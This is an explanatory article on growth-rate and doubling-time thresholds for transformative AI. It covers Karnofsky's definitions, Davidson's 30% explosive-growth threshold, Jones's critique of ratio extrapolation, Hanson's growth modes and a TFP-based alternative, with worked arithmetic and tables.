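# Growth-rate and doubling-time thresholds for transformative AI

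## What does a growth threshold for transformative AI measure?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters use the term to discuss AI's effects on the world without considering whether a machine thinks as humans do. A growth threshold is a rate of economic growth, such as 30% a year, and AI counts as transformative if it pushes the world economy to that rate. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Several people have proposed such thresholds since 2018, with different numbers and for different purposes.

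### The definitions of 2016

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the usual definition of transformative AI. It defines it "roughly and conceptually" as AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one farming or industry brought about. Holden Karnofsky was then at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority and wanted a way to think about how large the stakes were. Karnofsky chose farming and industry because he thought they had changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently, and because a funder looking for the most important causes should ask how a development compares with the largest ones in history.

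Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI meets it if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of all wages, or both.
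- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Neither definition contains a growth figure. Their only numerical thresholds, a majority of jobs and half of world wages, concern what AI systems can do. A system could pass the jobs test in a laboratory while the world economy kept growing at 3%, because firms had not yet bought it or regulators had not yet allowed it. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he said that neither strictly implies the other, and he called the detailed version "far from precise".

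He also attached a forecast to it, giving transformative AI at least a 10% probability of arriving within 20 years. On these definitions, two reasonable people could look at the same world in 2036 and score that forecast differently.

Three years later, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* (2019) that most people who encountered the definition also misunderstood how large a change it meant. He attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a similar-sounding phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the so-called second and third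 industrial revolutions.

The charts show the scale vividly, but they don't define a threshold. Much of the appeal of a growth rate is that it does, and economic growth of 30% a year would be hard to mistake for the effect of a good decade in the software industry.

### What the economy is doing now

World output, or gross world product, is the value of all the goods and services produced worldwide in a year. It equals the number of people multiplied by their average income, so it can double because the population doubles, average income doubles, or some mixture of the two. It can also rise when the world makes the same number of products at a higher quality. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, another Open Philanthropy publication, gives the example of phones and laptops.

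All the thresholds concern real growth, which is growth adjusted for inflation. The adjustment makes a substantial difference to doubling times. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projects inflation of 3.9% for the G20 economies in 2026. In an economy with that inflation and real growth of 3.2%, the money value of output would double in about ten years, but the quantity of goods and services produced would take 22 years to double.

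In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in real terms in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025 (Business Standard, *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook*, 2026). In December, the OECD forecast growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028 (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). These rates are close to the average since 1900, which Davidson puts at about 3% a year.

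Average world growth depends on how one weights countries. The IMF's headline figure weights them by purchasing power, meaning what money buys locally, which gives fast-growing poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates would. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table of the forecast on exchange-rate weights. The choice of weights moves the baseline by tenths of a point, or perhaps half a point, which hardly matters for a threshold of 30% but matters more for one that is a multiple of "recent growth". No large economy is near the thresholds. The IMF forecasts growth of 7.0% for India, the fastest-growing major economy, and 2.3% for the United States.

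Growth per head is the rate at which output per person rises. If the population grows by 1% and output per head by 2%, total output grows by 1.01 × 1.02 − 1, or 3.02%. In the richest economies, output per head has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1900, usually rounded to 2% a year. Economists watch this rate closely because these countries have nobody ahead of them to copy, so it is a rough guide to the pace of new technology. Growth in total world output also reflects population growth and poorer countries catching up. Davidson notes that catch-up raised world growth between 1900 and 1960 even though growth per head in the richest economies was not accelerating.

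Most of the AI thresholds use total world output rather than output per person. At 30% growth a year the choice makes little difference, because if the human population grew by 1%, output per person would still grow by nearly 29%.

AI already contributes to today's growth figures. The IMF credits investment in AI infrastructure with offsetting much of the damage from the year's energy shock, but this effect comes mainly from building data centres and making chips, so it is little evidence of how much AI raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Xinhua reports an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth at current levels of adoption, provided that people come to use it more widely and intensively. If all of that fed through to output, world growth would rise from 3.2% to between 3.4% and 3.8%. That would be a welcome increase, but growth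 would still be less than a fifth of 20% a year, the bottom of the 20–30% range that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy proposed in 2020.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Some thresholds are growth rates and others are doubling times, so it helps to be able to move between them. Let output grow at a constant rate g each year, written as a decimal, so that 3% is 0.03. After one year output is (1 + g) times what it was, after two years (1 + g)², and after T years (1 + g)^T. Output has doubled when

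(1 + g)^T = 2.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and therefore

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

An economy growing 3% a year doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.03 = 0.6931 / 0.02956, or 23.4 years. The annual growth rate needed to double in T years is g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so doubling every four years requires growth of 18.9% a year.

| Constant annual growth | Doubling time (years) | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
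|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 9.05% | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 18.9% | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 |

The last column shows how quickly economies growing at different rates diverge in size. The doubling times for 20% and 30% growth differ by little more than a year, but after a decade an economy growing at 30% is more than twice the size of one growing at 20%.

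The rule of 70 estimates doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. It works at low rates because ln(1 + g) is then almost equal to g, but it becomes unreliable at the rates that matter for transformative AI. At 3% growth it gives 23.3 years, which is nearly exact. At 30% it gives 2.3 years when the true answer is 2.6, and at 100% it gives 0.7 years when the true answer is one year.

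These doubling times assume a constant growth rate. If growth is speeding up, an economy that reaches 30% annual growth this year will double sooner than the table implies.

### Ten times faster, in two senses

Because that logarithm is curved, the most common way of describing a growth threshold, "ten times faster", is ambiguous. It can mean multiplying the annual growth rate by ten, from 3% to 30%, or dividing the doubling time by ten, from 23.4 years to 2.34. Dividing the doubling time by ten requires growth of 34.4% a year, because ten years of 3% growth must fit into one year, and 1.03^10 is 1.344.

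Davidson's explanation of what 30% would look like contains both versions. He takes growth ten times faster to mean 30% a year, then describes it as ten years of ordinary growth in one, with a century of economic progress in each decade. But a century at 3% multiplies output by 19.2, while a decade at 30% multiplies it by 13.8. Growth would have to be 34.4% a year for the two to match. He was writing for a general audience, and his doubling time of "2–3 years" covers both readings, so the gap doesn't affect his argument, though it would matter to someone settling a bet.

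The ambiguity disappears if growth compounds continuously instead of once a year. Output then grows as e^(rt), where r is the continuous rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. Multiplying r by ten cuts the doubling time to a tenth. Annual growth of 3% is a continuous rate of 2.96%. Ten times this is 29.6%, which converts back to an annual rate of 34.4% again.

The phrase also leaves the baseline growth rate unspecified. Ten times the IMF's figure for 2025 is 35%, and ten times its forecast for 2026 is 31%. An oil shock in the base year shouldn't affect whether AI counts as transformative, so the sensible baseline is a long-run average, usually 3%.

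### What growth leaves out

A growth threshold is narrower than Karnofsky's original idea of transformative AI. His detailed definition includes surveillance and autonomous weapons, and either could overturn the world's political order without raising production much. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance might be as large a break in history as the factory system, even if world output grew at 2% a year throughout.

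Growth is also a late indicator. Muehlhauser observes in a footnote that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had happened, and he thought AI's impact might become "locked in" in the same way. A funder who watched only output figures would notice the change well after it was too late to influence the outcome.

A growth threshold measures how fast the total value of production is rising, so growth can meet it without being uniform or good. Davidson allows that fundamental physics might advance no faster than today while other sectors more than made up for it. He also warns that explosive growth would not necessarily be good, since that depends on how it affects human welfare and the planet.

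These are the main ones, in order of date:

- World output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year: Paul Christiano, 2018, as a test of whether the arrival of powerful AI is gradual.
- World output grows at about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate: Ajeya Cotra, 2020.
- World output grows at more than 30% a year, or "explosive growth": Tom Davidson, 2021.
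- Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grows at three to five times its historical average for a sustained period: Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, 2025.

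## Why does "explosive growth" begin at 30% a year?

Tom Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which he wrote to check his colleague Ajeya Cotra's forecasts. Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20–30% a year, and in a draft report she gave it a probability of roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson thought these probabilities were high for such an extraordinary claim and asked whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss them. Good evidence that the world economy would keep growing at about 3% a year until 2100 would rule out both explosive growth and Cotra's version of transformative AI this century.

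Davidson's 30% threshold is the top of Cotra's range, so it is more useful for defending her forecasts than for attacking them. If 30% growth is plausible, 20% growth is too. But an economist who proved that growth could never reach 30% would not rule out most of her range, because AI that made the world economy grow at 25% a year would still be transformative by her definition.

Davidson sets the threshold at 30% by definition, and argues only about whether growth could get that high. The figure is ten times 3%, the rounded average annual growth rate since 1900. He doesn't claim that anything happens at 30% that wouldn't happen at 25% or 35%.

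In the blog post that accompanied the report, Davidson gives two examples of what a decade's growth in a single year would look like. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and offered half an hour of talk time, and by 2021 about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At the faster pace, that change would have taken about four years.

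### The step from 3% to 30%

Growth of 30% a year looks like the next step in a historical sequence of tenfold increases. David Roodman, another of Davidson's colleagues, compiled estimates of world output in which growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first increase took thousands of years and the next took a few hundred, so a simple extrapolation puts the rise to 30% within a few decades.

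Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop. New ideas, such as better farming techniques, allowed the world to feed more people, and more people came up with more ideas. The loop broke in about 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as they became wealthier. Since then, extra output has raised incomes instead of population, and growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly constant. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because people could use the extra output to build more AI systems, which would come up with more ideas.

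If the sequence had continued, explosive growth would have begun in the 1940s. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and about 500 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%, which is nearly thirteen times quicker. Another speed-up of the same size would have taken it from 3% to 30% in about 40 years. Anyone who uses the sequence to forecast 30% growth today therefore needs to explain why it stopped and why it might start again. Davidson attributes the stop to falling birth rates and argues that AI could restart it.

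The early figures are also very uncertain. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE until about 1600. The researcher Ben Garfinkel proposed a single slow rise between 1500 and 1900, and if he is right, there is no pattern of repeated tenfold increases to extrapolate. The economist Robin Hanson described history as distinct periods of steady growth separated by jumps. He tentatively predicted from the size of past jumps that after the next one the world economy would double every two weeks or less, which is far faster than 30% a year.

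The historical record does support the claim that growth can rise far above anything previously seen. Davidson uses it to answer the objection that no country has ever grown at anything like 30%. Somebody in 1750 who ruled out 3% growth because the world had never exceeded 0.3% would have been wrong. This is a good reply, but it would work equally well for a threshold of 15% or 50%. The data also give no reason to make the next step from 3% a tenfold increase rather than a tripling, which would put the threshold at 9%.

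Many of the growth models that Davidson examines don't single out 30% either. Once AI can replace workers in these models, growth keeps rising, and 30% is just a rate that the economy passes on the way up. The exact line matters more in a cautious model that he adapts from Hanson, in which some input that nobody can make more of, such as land, holds the economy back. If the number of workers is constant, output eventually grows at

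g = αg_A / (1 − α),

where g_A is the rate at which technology makes capital more productive and α is capital's share of output, with both rates continuous. Suppose that machines take over all human work and land's share is 10%. Then α is 0.9, and output grows nine times as fast as technology improves. Annual growth passes 20% when technology is improving by about 2% a year, but it passes 30% only when technology is improving by about 2.9%. At 2.5%, the economy would grow by about 25% a year, permanently, and would never count as explosive.

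### What economists expected

Davidson's most compelling evidence from mainstream economics against explosive growth is a survey that Christensen and colleagues published in 2018. They asked experts nominated by a panel of peers to estimate the average annual growth of world output per head up to 2100. Each expert gave a median and several other percentiles. Davidson reports that all the experts were 90% confident that the average would be below 5%, though in an appendix he says only that nobody's 90th percentile exceeded 6%. The experts' combined estimate had a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

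Davidson has several reservations about the survey. The experts saw growth data for 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent American growth, but they saw nothing about the acceleration of growth over a longer period or about how AI might affect growth. They rated their own expertise at an average of 6 out of 10, where 5 meant that they had studied the subject without specialising in it. Nobody asked them about explosive growth, or about any outcome that they thought less than 10% likely, so an expert could have believed in a 9% chance of explosive growth without the answers revealing it. Davidson thinks this is unlikely, because the answers fit a normal distribution that would put the chance far below 1%.

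He also doesn't discuss how the survey's eighty-year average can hide a late explosion. If output per head grew by 2% a year from 2020 to 2095 and then by 30% a year for five years, the average would be only 3.6%. An expert could have given this scenario a probability well above 10% and still been 90% confident of an average below 5%. Probably few of the experts had such a scenario in mind, but their answers are much better evidence against explosive growth by 2050 than against explosive growth in the 2090s.

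Other long-range forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the growth models that Davidson found in forecasts to 2100 assume that technology in the leading economies will keep improving at about its recent average rate, which rules out explosive growth from the start. This assumption fits the data since 1900 well, but that fit doesn't show whether AI would change the pattern.

### The projected date for 30% growth

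Roodman's model leads to the opposite conclusion. He fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks and for the possibility that growth speeds up as output rises. The model's median date for the first year of growth above 30% is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson gives slightly different figures in an appendix, with a median of 2044 and a range of 2033 to 2063.

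The fit to recent decades is much worse. The model's median prediction for growth in 2020 is about 7%, more than twice the actual rate of recent years. Roodman treated random shocks at different times as independent, so a long run of slow growth does little to lower the projection for the next year. The projection therefore starts from too high a rate and reaches 30% too early.

Davidson built a variant that starts from the world's actual growth rate. Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time world output has doubled. His variant projects output one period at a time, multiplying the growth rate after each period by a factor drawn at random from the historical record, with more weight on recent history. On his preferred settings, the median date for explosive growth moves to 2093, with still a 10% chance that it happens by 2036 and about a 15% chance that it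 never does.

A simplified calculation without the random draws shows where a date in the 2090s comes from. If growth starts at 3% and rises by 40% with each doubling of output, it reaches about 32% after seven doublings. These take about 76 years in total, including 23 for the first. The last takes little more than three years, at a growth rate of about 23%, so a 20% threshold instead of 30% would bring the date forward by only three or four years.

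The choice of data has a much larger effect. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model, the median date moved to 2098 with data starting in 1300 and to 2213 with data starting in 1800. He warns that the model fits these shorter series badly, so the exact years mean little. But a date in the 2040s clearly depends on estimates of what people produced thousands of years ago.

Neither projection accounts for when AI will be able to do human work. Roodman's model also assumes that more output leads to more people, which has not been true in rich countries since the late nineteenth century, so Davidson would trust its prediction of accelerating growth only if AI systems could replace human workers. This makes 2043 a poor forecast of when AI will cause 30% growth. Growth would reach 30% that year if it quickly caught up with its old pattern and kept following it.

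### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He gets this lower bound by multiplying the probability that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it then leads to explosive growth (more than a third). His central estimate is about 25% in the blog post and about 30% in an appendix to the report.

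In the appendix, he explains how he arrived at a 30% chance of explosive growth. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any task a top-quality human could do remotely. He thinks AI with this sort of effect on the economy would have an 80% chance of producing explosive growth if there were no unexpected bottleneck, and he puts the chance of such a bottleneck at 25%. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.8 and 0.75 gives 27%. He adds a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI and rounds the total. He doesn't claim much precision, and says that on another day he might have chosen 15% or 60%.

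The bottlenecks that worry him include raw materials that people can't extract faster, experiments that take a fixed amount of time, and regulation. Even China, which grew an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, was copying technology from richer countries for much of that time. Davidson replies that people manage businesses that grow 30% a year and that bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions. These comparisons are weak. A fast-growing business can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, but the world economy has no larger economy to draw on. Davidson's better argument is that anyone who could remove a bottleneck would have an enormous incentive to do so, and that one country doing it would be enough.

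He considers stagnation at least as likely as an explosion. He gives a probability of at least 25%, with a central estimate of about 40%, that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing about 1.4% a year. On the theory he favours, each further advance has become harder to find, so the world has kept growth steady since 1900 only by employing ever more researchers. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will also grow more slowly, unless AI systems take over the work.

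In the appendix, Davidson counts growth as explosive only if output per head grows by more than 30% a year for over ten years. He assigns a probability of about 8% to growth per head exceeding 5% for more than twenty years without becoming explosive. Most cases in which growth peaks at 25% belong in this group, so lowering the threshold to 20% would probably add only a few percentage points to his 30% probability of explosive growth. He expects AI that can replace most workers to raise growth well above either threshold unless a bottleneck prevents it.

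### How 30% became ten times 2%

Erdil and Besiroglu used Davidson's number in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), a review for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In the 2024 revision, they define growth as explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. They cite Davidson's definition as consistent with theirs and offer no separate argument for 30%.

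Comparing output with its previous peak improves the definition in one respect, by excluding growth that only recovers lost output. If a disaster cut world output by 30% and output then grew by 35% in a year, the economy would pass a simple test of 30% growth while remaining about 5% smaller than before the disaster.

In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, which is higher than Davidson's 30%. Davidson's figure already allows for the chance that sufficiently advanced AI doesn't arrive in time, and his estimate if it does arrive is about 60%. The review mistakenly describes the 30% as conditional on such AI being developed.

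They also change the baseline. They describe explosive growth as an order of magnitude faster than what is typical "in today's frontier economies", the richest and most technologically advanced ones. Output per head in these economies grows by about 2% a year, and ten times this is 20%. Total output grows slightly faster because the population also grows. The IMF forecasts growth of 2.3% for the United States in 2026, and ten times this is 23%. Growing ten times faster means 30% only if the baseline is the world average of about 3%, so their description implies a threshold seven to ten percentage points below their formal one.

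World output is the fairer baseline because the threshold applies to world output, and growth per head in the richest countries leaves out population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. A 20% threshold would be a reasonable reading of "ten times faster" for output per head in the richest countries, but it would be less than seven times the usual growth rate of world output.

One model in the review shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that technology stands still and that the economy grows by investing part of its output in equipment and AI workers. They estimate that hardware to match a human brain's computation costs about $15,000, based on computer prices at the time and a best guess at how much computation the brain does. If an AI system with this much hardware could do an average American worker's job, growth would exceed 30% as long as people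 saved at least 20% of output. Steady growth in this model is roughly proportional to the saving rate, so reaching a 20% growth threshold would require saving only about 13–14%.

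## Is multiplying growth by ten the right comparison?

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and praised its balance, but thought 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson treats an earlier tenfold rise in growth, from 0.3% to 3%, as a loose precedent for another, from 3% to 30%. Jones accepted that growth had accelerated enormously by the late nineteenth century, but he thought a ratio was the wrong thing to extrapolate.

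### Ratios that start near zero

A ratio of growth rates depends heavily on the lower rate, and nobody knows exactly how fast the world economy grew before it accelerated. If it grew by 0.3% a year, growth has since risen tenfold, to 3%. If it grew by 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and another such rise would bring it to 300%. If it didn't grow at all, the ratio is infinite, and Jones asked whether we should then conclude that infinite growth is possible. The increase in percentage points is almost the same in all three cases, between 2.7 and 3.

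| Growth before the acceleration | Ratio of 3% to that rate | 3% multiplied by the same ratio | Points gained | 3% plus the same points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% | 2.7 | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% | 2.97 | 5.97% |
| 0% | infinite | no finite rate | 3 | 6% |

Jones concluded that history shows growth can rise by about three percentage points, but that no one has observed a rise close to thirty. He didn't say where the next acceleration might end, but another three points would bring world economic growth to about 6%.

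He had good reason to think the starting rate was low. People below a certain income starve, so incomes can't have been rising at modern rates for very long. Jones takes this argument from the economist Lant Pritchett, and puts US income per head at about 100 times the starvation threshold. Growth of 2% a year multiplies income by 100 in 233 years, so growth per head must have been close to zero for most of history. Total output grew a little faster because the population was rising, so the infinite ratio is really a problem for growth per head.

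Adding percentage points has a worse record than Jones's arithmetic suggests. In his reply to the review, Davidson imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One notes that it has already risen tenfold, from 0.03% to 0.3%, and won't rule out another tenfold rise. The other answers that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points. By the second economist's reasoning, growth might have reached 0.6%, a fifth of the rate the world economy later reached.

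The first economist turns out to be right, but this supports multiplying by ten less than it seems to, because somebody chose the markers 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% to be ten times apart. Any rise from near zero to 3% passes all three, whether growth multiplies repeatedly or jumps once.

Davidson also suggested keeping the ratio from becoming infinite by counting only starting rates that societies had kept up for several consecutive doublings of world output. This excludes zero, since an economy that isn't growing never doubles, but it doesn't clearly select 0.3%. One doubling at that rate takes 231 years, and if growth was accelerating smoothly, the world never stayed at any one rate for several doublings. The slow growth of farming societies is a better candidate, and it gives a ratio well above ten.

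### Does it help that 3% was once unprecedented?

In the report itself, Davidson answers the objection that 30% growth is far outside the observed range by noting that 3% growth once was too. He concedes that a tenfold increase in the growth rate by 2100 would be faster than any before it, since it would have to happen within 80 years and the last one took about 150, even if it began as late as 1750. But he adds that these increases have been getting faster, so an economist in 1700 who expected the next one to take thousands of years, like the previous one, would have been badly wrong.

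This shows that growth can exceed its past maximum, which Jones accepts. He asks how far growth could exceed its present maximum, and past surprises don't help answer that question.

The conversation in 1600 does address the objection about ratios. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient growth rate and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. He still thought it a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30% growth just because it sounds crazy.

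### What 25 years at 30% would mean

Jones also thought that 30% growth is much harder to imagine than it sounds. If income per head doubles every 2.5 years, it doubles ten times in 25 years and becomes 1,024 times as high, which he rounded to 1,000. He said that since American income is now about 100 times the starvation threshold, those 25 years would have to contain all the technological and productivity gains of human history ten times over.

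His doubling time is slightly too short. At exactly 30% a year, income doubles every 2.64 years, and after 25 years it is 1.3^25, or about 705, times as high. Doubling every 2.5 years requires 32% annual growth. The error matters little, because an economy growing at 30% would still be a thousand times as large after 26.3 years.

"Ten times over" is harder to defend, because Jones gets it by dividing 1,000 by 100. Both numbers are multiples, and dividing one by the other doesn't measure how much progress either involved. The climb from starvation to present American incomes took 6.6 doublings, and 25 years of 30% growth would add 9.5, or about 1.4 times as many. In dollars, the new gains would be about 700 times all the gains so far. The illustration therefore depends on the same choice between ratios and differences that Jones raised about growth rates.

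Davidson objected that much early progress went into feeding more people, so a comparison of incomes leaves that progress out. Jones accepted that he might have overstated the comparison, and said that what mattered was how long the growth lasted. A century of 30% annual growth would multiply income by about 250 billion, which he considered practically infinite. He found a single decade more plausible.

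### Jones's other doubts

The rest of the review is about whether an economy could change that fast. Doubling productivity every 2.5 years would almost certainly require new equipment everywhere, and the people who own the old equipment or were trained to use it would try to block the change. Most of the world's population already lives in countries that haven't managed to adopt existing technology.

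Jones's strongest example is computing. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet American economic growth has, if anything, slowed. Calculations became so cheap that further improvement adds little to the value of output, while people spend a growing share of their income on things that are hard to improve, such as travelling across town or having a broken bone set. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

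The two men tried to estimate how tightly such bottlenecks would bind. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and becomes infinitely productive at them. Jones calculated that income per head would rise by only 50%, while Davidson made it a fourfold increase. A standard formula shows where they differ. If the two halves of the economy start out equal, output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ),

where A is the productivity of the automated half and ρ is a negative number that is further from zero when the halves are harder to substitute for each other. As A grows without limit, Y rises towards 2^(−1/ρ). Davidson's value of −½ for ρ gives 4, while Jones's answer needs a value of about −1.7. Growth of 30% would use up a 50% gain in a year and a half and a fourfold gain in just over five years. On either estimate, automating half the economy wouldn't by itself sustain 30% growth for a decade.

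Davidson suggested that much of the growth could come from spreading what rich people already have. Some people consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average of about $10,000 per head, and raising everyone to that level in 18 years would take growth of 30% a year. Jones, who had taken the 30% to mean growth in the most advanced economies, replied that this was a theory of catch-up, and that AI would have to overcome the corruption, conflict and weak property rights that keep countries poor. The threshold applies to world output, so catch-up would count towards it. But Davidson's main argument is about AI replacing workers, and doesn't explain how AI would fix bad government. Davidson answered that AI could at least supply the skilled labour that poor countries lack.

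### Hanson's larger jumps

Anyone who applies a past growth ratio to the future has to choose which one, and ten is one of the smaller candidates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world output into periods of steady growth, called modes. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was therefore about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and is about 144 times as fast under industry as it was under farming.

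Hanson then supposes that the next mode will speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one did. He uses two economic jumps and one from biology, treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. These give a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, which he calls a remarkably precise estimate. The estimate is much less precise as an annual rate, because an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks becomes almost 7 million times larger in a year (growth of nearly 700 million per cent), while one that doubles every 1.3 weeks becomes more than a trillion times larger.

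The preferred model also fits current growth poorly. A 6.3-year doubling time means growth of 11.6% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson explains the gap by saying that the change from farming to industry is still under way, with the two modes contributing equally in 2020. Under his formula, growth at that point is midway between the two modes' rates, or about 5.7% a year, but the world economy has kept growing at about 3%.

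His other model adds four exponential curves together. It splits the industrial acceleration into two smaller jumps, to a doubling time of 58 years and then 15, which changes the forecast. The next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A doubling time of 4 years means growth of 18.9% a year, well short of Davidson's threshold, while 0.05 years means growth of about 105 million per cent a year. In the one test he reports, Hanson fitted both models to data ending in 1900. The four-curve model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted only 22-fold.

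Hanson has also given other ranges. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an online message from 1998, he suggested a doubling time between one month and four years. A decade later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that output doubles every 15 years now and doubled every 900 years under farming. He predicted another speed-up of between 60 and 250 times, and a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by that speed-up gives three weeks to three months. Even a three-month doubling time means growth of 1,500% a year.

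Hanson knew this was speculative, and wrote in the abstract of his final version only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers it a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a pattern at all. With so few jumps to compare, a pattern would be hard to detect.

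The same history therefore yields very different thresholds, depending on what one carries forward:

| What stays the same next time | Resulting growth a year |
|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | about 6% |
| Ratio of growth rates, starting from 0.3% | 30% |
| Ratio of doubling times, from Hanson's farming mode to today's 3% | about 215% |
| Ratio between modes, Hanson's four-curve model | 19% to about 105 million % |
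| Ratio between modes, Hanson's preferred model | nearly 700 million % or more |

The third row uses Hanson's doubling time of 909 years for farming and 23.4 years for industry, which is the actual doubling time of a world economy growing at 3%. This avoids his doubtful figure for industry. It also meets Davidson's condition that the starting rate should have lasted for several doublings, since farming lasted for more than seven. Someone who accepts that condition has a better historical case for 215% than for 30%.

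### What history can settle

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu make the best case on each side in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in 2023, without relying on any of these extrapolations. They discuss AI that can do most or all human work and count growth as explosive if it is at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu, a co-author of the Epoch AI review, puts the chance of explosive growth at 65% once such AI is in use. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, puts it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability near the bottom of the explosive range.

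Besiroglu argues that accelerations on this scale are something of a historical norm, since farming and then industry each brought one. He adds that several East Asian economies have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer countries. He thinks these precedents rule out starting from a tiny probability of explosive growth, so people have to judge the case for roughly 20% growth on its merits, but he doesn't claim they make explosive growth likely.

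Clancy grants that the accelerations happened, and that they give some chance of another. But he notes that few people attribute any of them to a sudden influx of intelligence, which is what AI is supposed to provide. He also points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life more recently, while American growth per head stayed at about 2% a year. He explains this with a model co-developed by Benjamin Jones. If machines take over 1% of the tasks involved in innovation each year, the people they free can work on the remaining tasks. But if every task also takes 1% more work each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant.

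Besiroglu replies that earlier machines took over small parts of production, and each required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do anything a person can might take over many tasks at once. Clancy agrees that full automation, or much faster automation, could break the pattern. He doubts that either will happen, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks", from clinical trials to the time it takes crops to grow.

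Clancy's century of steady growth is better evidence than anything from the ancient past, because the data are good and machines took over a lot of work during it. But it involved only partial automation, so it can't show what would happen if people were no longer needed for any task, and neither can the record of farming and industry. Clancy ended the debate by proposing to meet again once GDP per head has tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth and six at 20%.

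## Why do some economists set the bar lower?

If the next acceleration adds as many percentage points to growth as the industrial revolution did, the world economy will grow by about 6% a year, and output will double every 12 years instead of every 23. That growth would be far below both Cotra's range and Davidson's threshold, but AI that caused it would have a good chance of counting as transformative under a definition that three economists proposed in 2025.

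Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) base their threshold on total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, counts AI as transformative if it increases TFP growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages" and the increase is sustained, according to a summary on Wladawsky-Berger's blog (2025).

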